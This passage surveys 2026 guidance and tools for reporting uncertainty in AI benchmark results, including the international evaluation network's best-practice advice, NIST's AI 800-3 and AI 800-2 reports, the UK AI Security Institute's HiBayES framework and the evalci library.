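Official guidance so far asks evaluators to report an interval and, separately, to check the test. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued joint advice for outside evaluators. Its *Best Practice* (2026) asks them to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. They should also compare automated judges with human graders on a representative sample, and may use several judges or prediction-powered inference. The guidance recommends varied items, to reduce the risk that "shared idiosyncrasies affect results", and private questions, to reduce contamination. It does not ask evaluators to include the results of these checks in the interval, and it does not cover how to interpret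 results.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) focuses on defining the quantity being estimated. Its February 2026 report, AI 800-3, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. In its announcement of the report, NIST says evaluators should state which they mean and disclose the assumptions of their statistical model. NIST tested its approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. A statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions. The difficulty estimates can also point to questions that may be faulty, which would help evaluators choose what to audit. But the "similar questions" would have similar faults, so neither kind of accuracy accounts for them.

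According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a companion draft on running benchmarks (AI 800-2) went out for public comment in January 2026 and has a section on analysing and reporting results. Full error budgets will take longer. In a report on a different set of AI measurements, NIST (2025) listed "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" among the methods it was still developing.

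The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES framework fits multilevel Bayesian models to grouped results, such as repeated attempts within tasks and tasks within subjects. Evaluators would report the range of plausible values for each capability. The model can include differences between judges or prompts if the data contain several of each. Otherwise, any allowance for these differences has to come from the prior.

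Toolkits automate the sampling part of the interval. Chandrahas's evalci library reports the difference between two models' scores with its interval, p-value and number of items, and can calculate how many items a test needs to detect a given difference. Its input table has columns for item, model and score, and optional columns for subset and repeated attempt. It has no column for the prompt, the judge or an auditor's verdict, so an evaluator who wants the interval to account for those has to add them separately.
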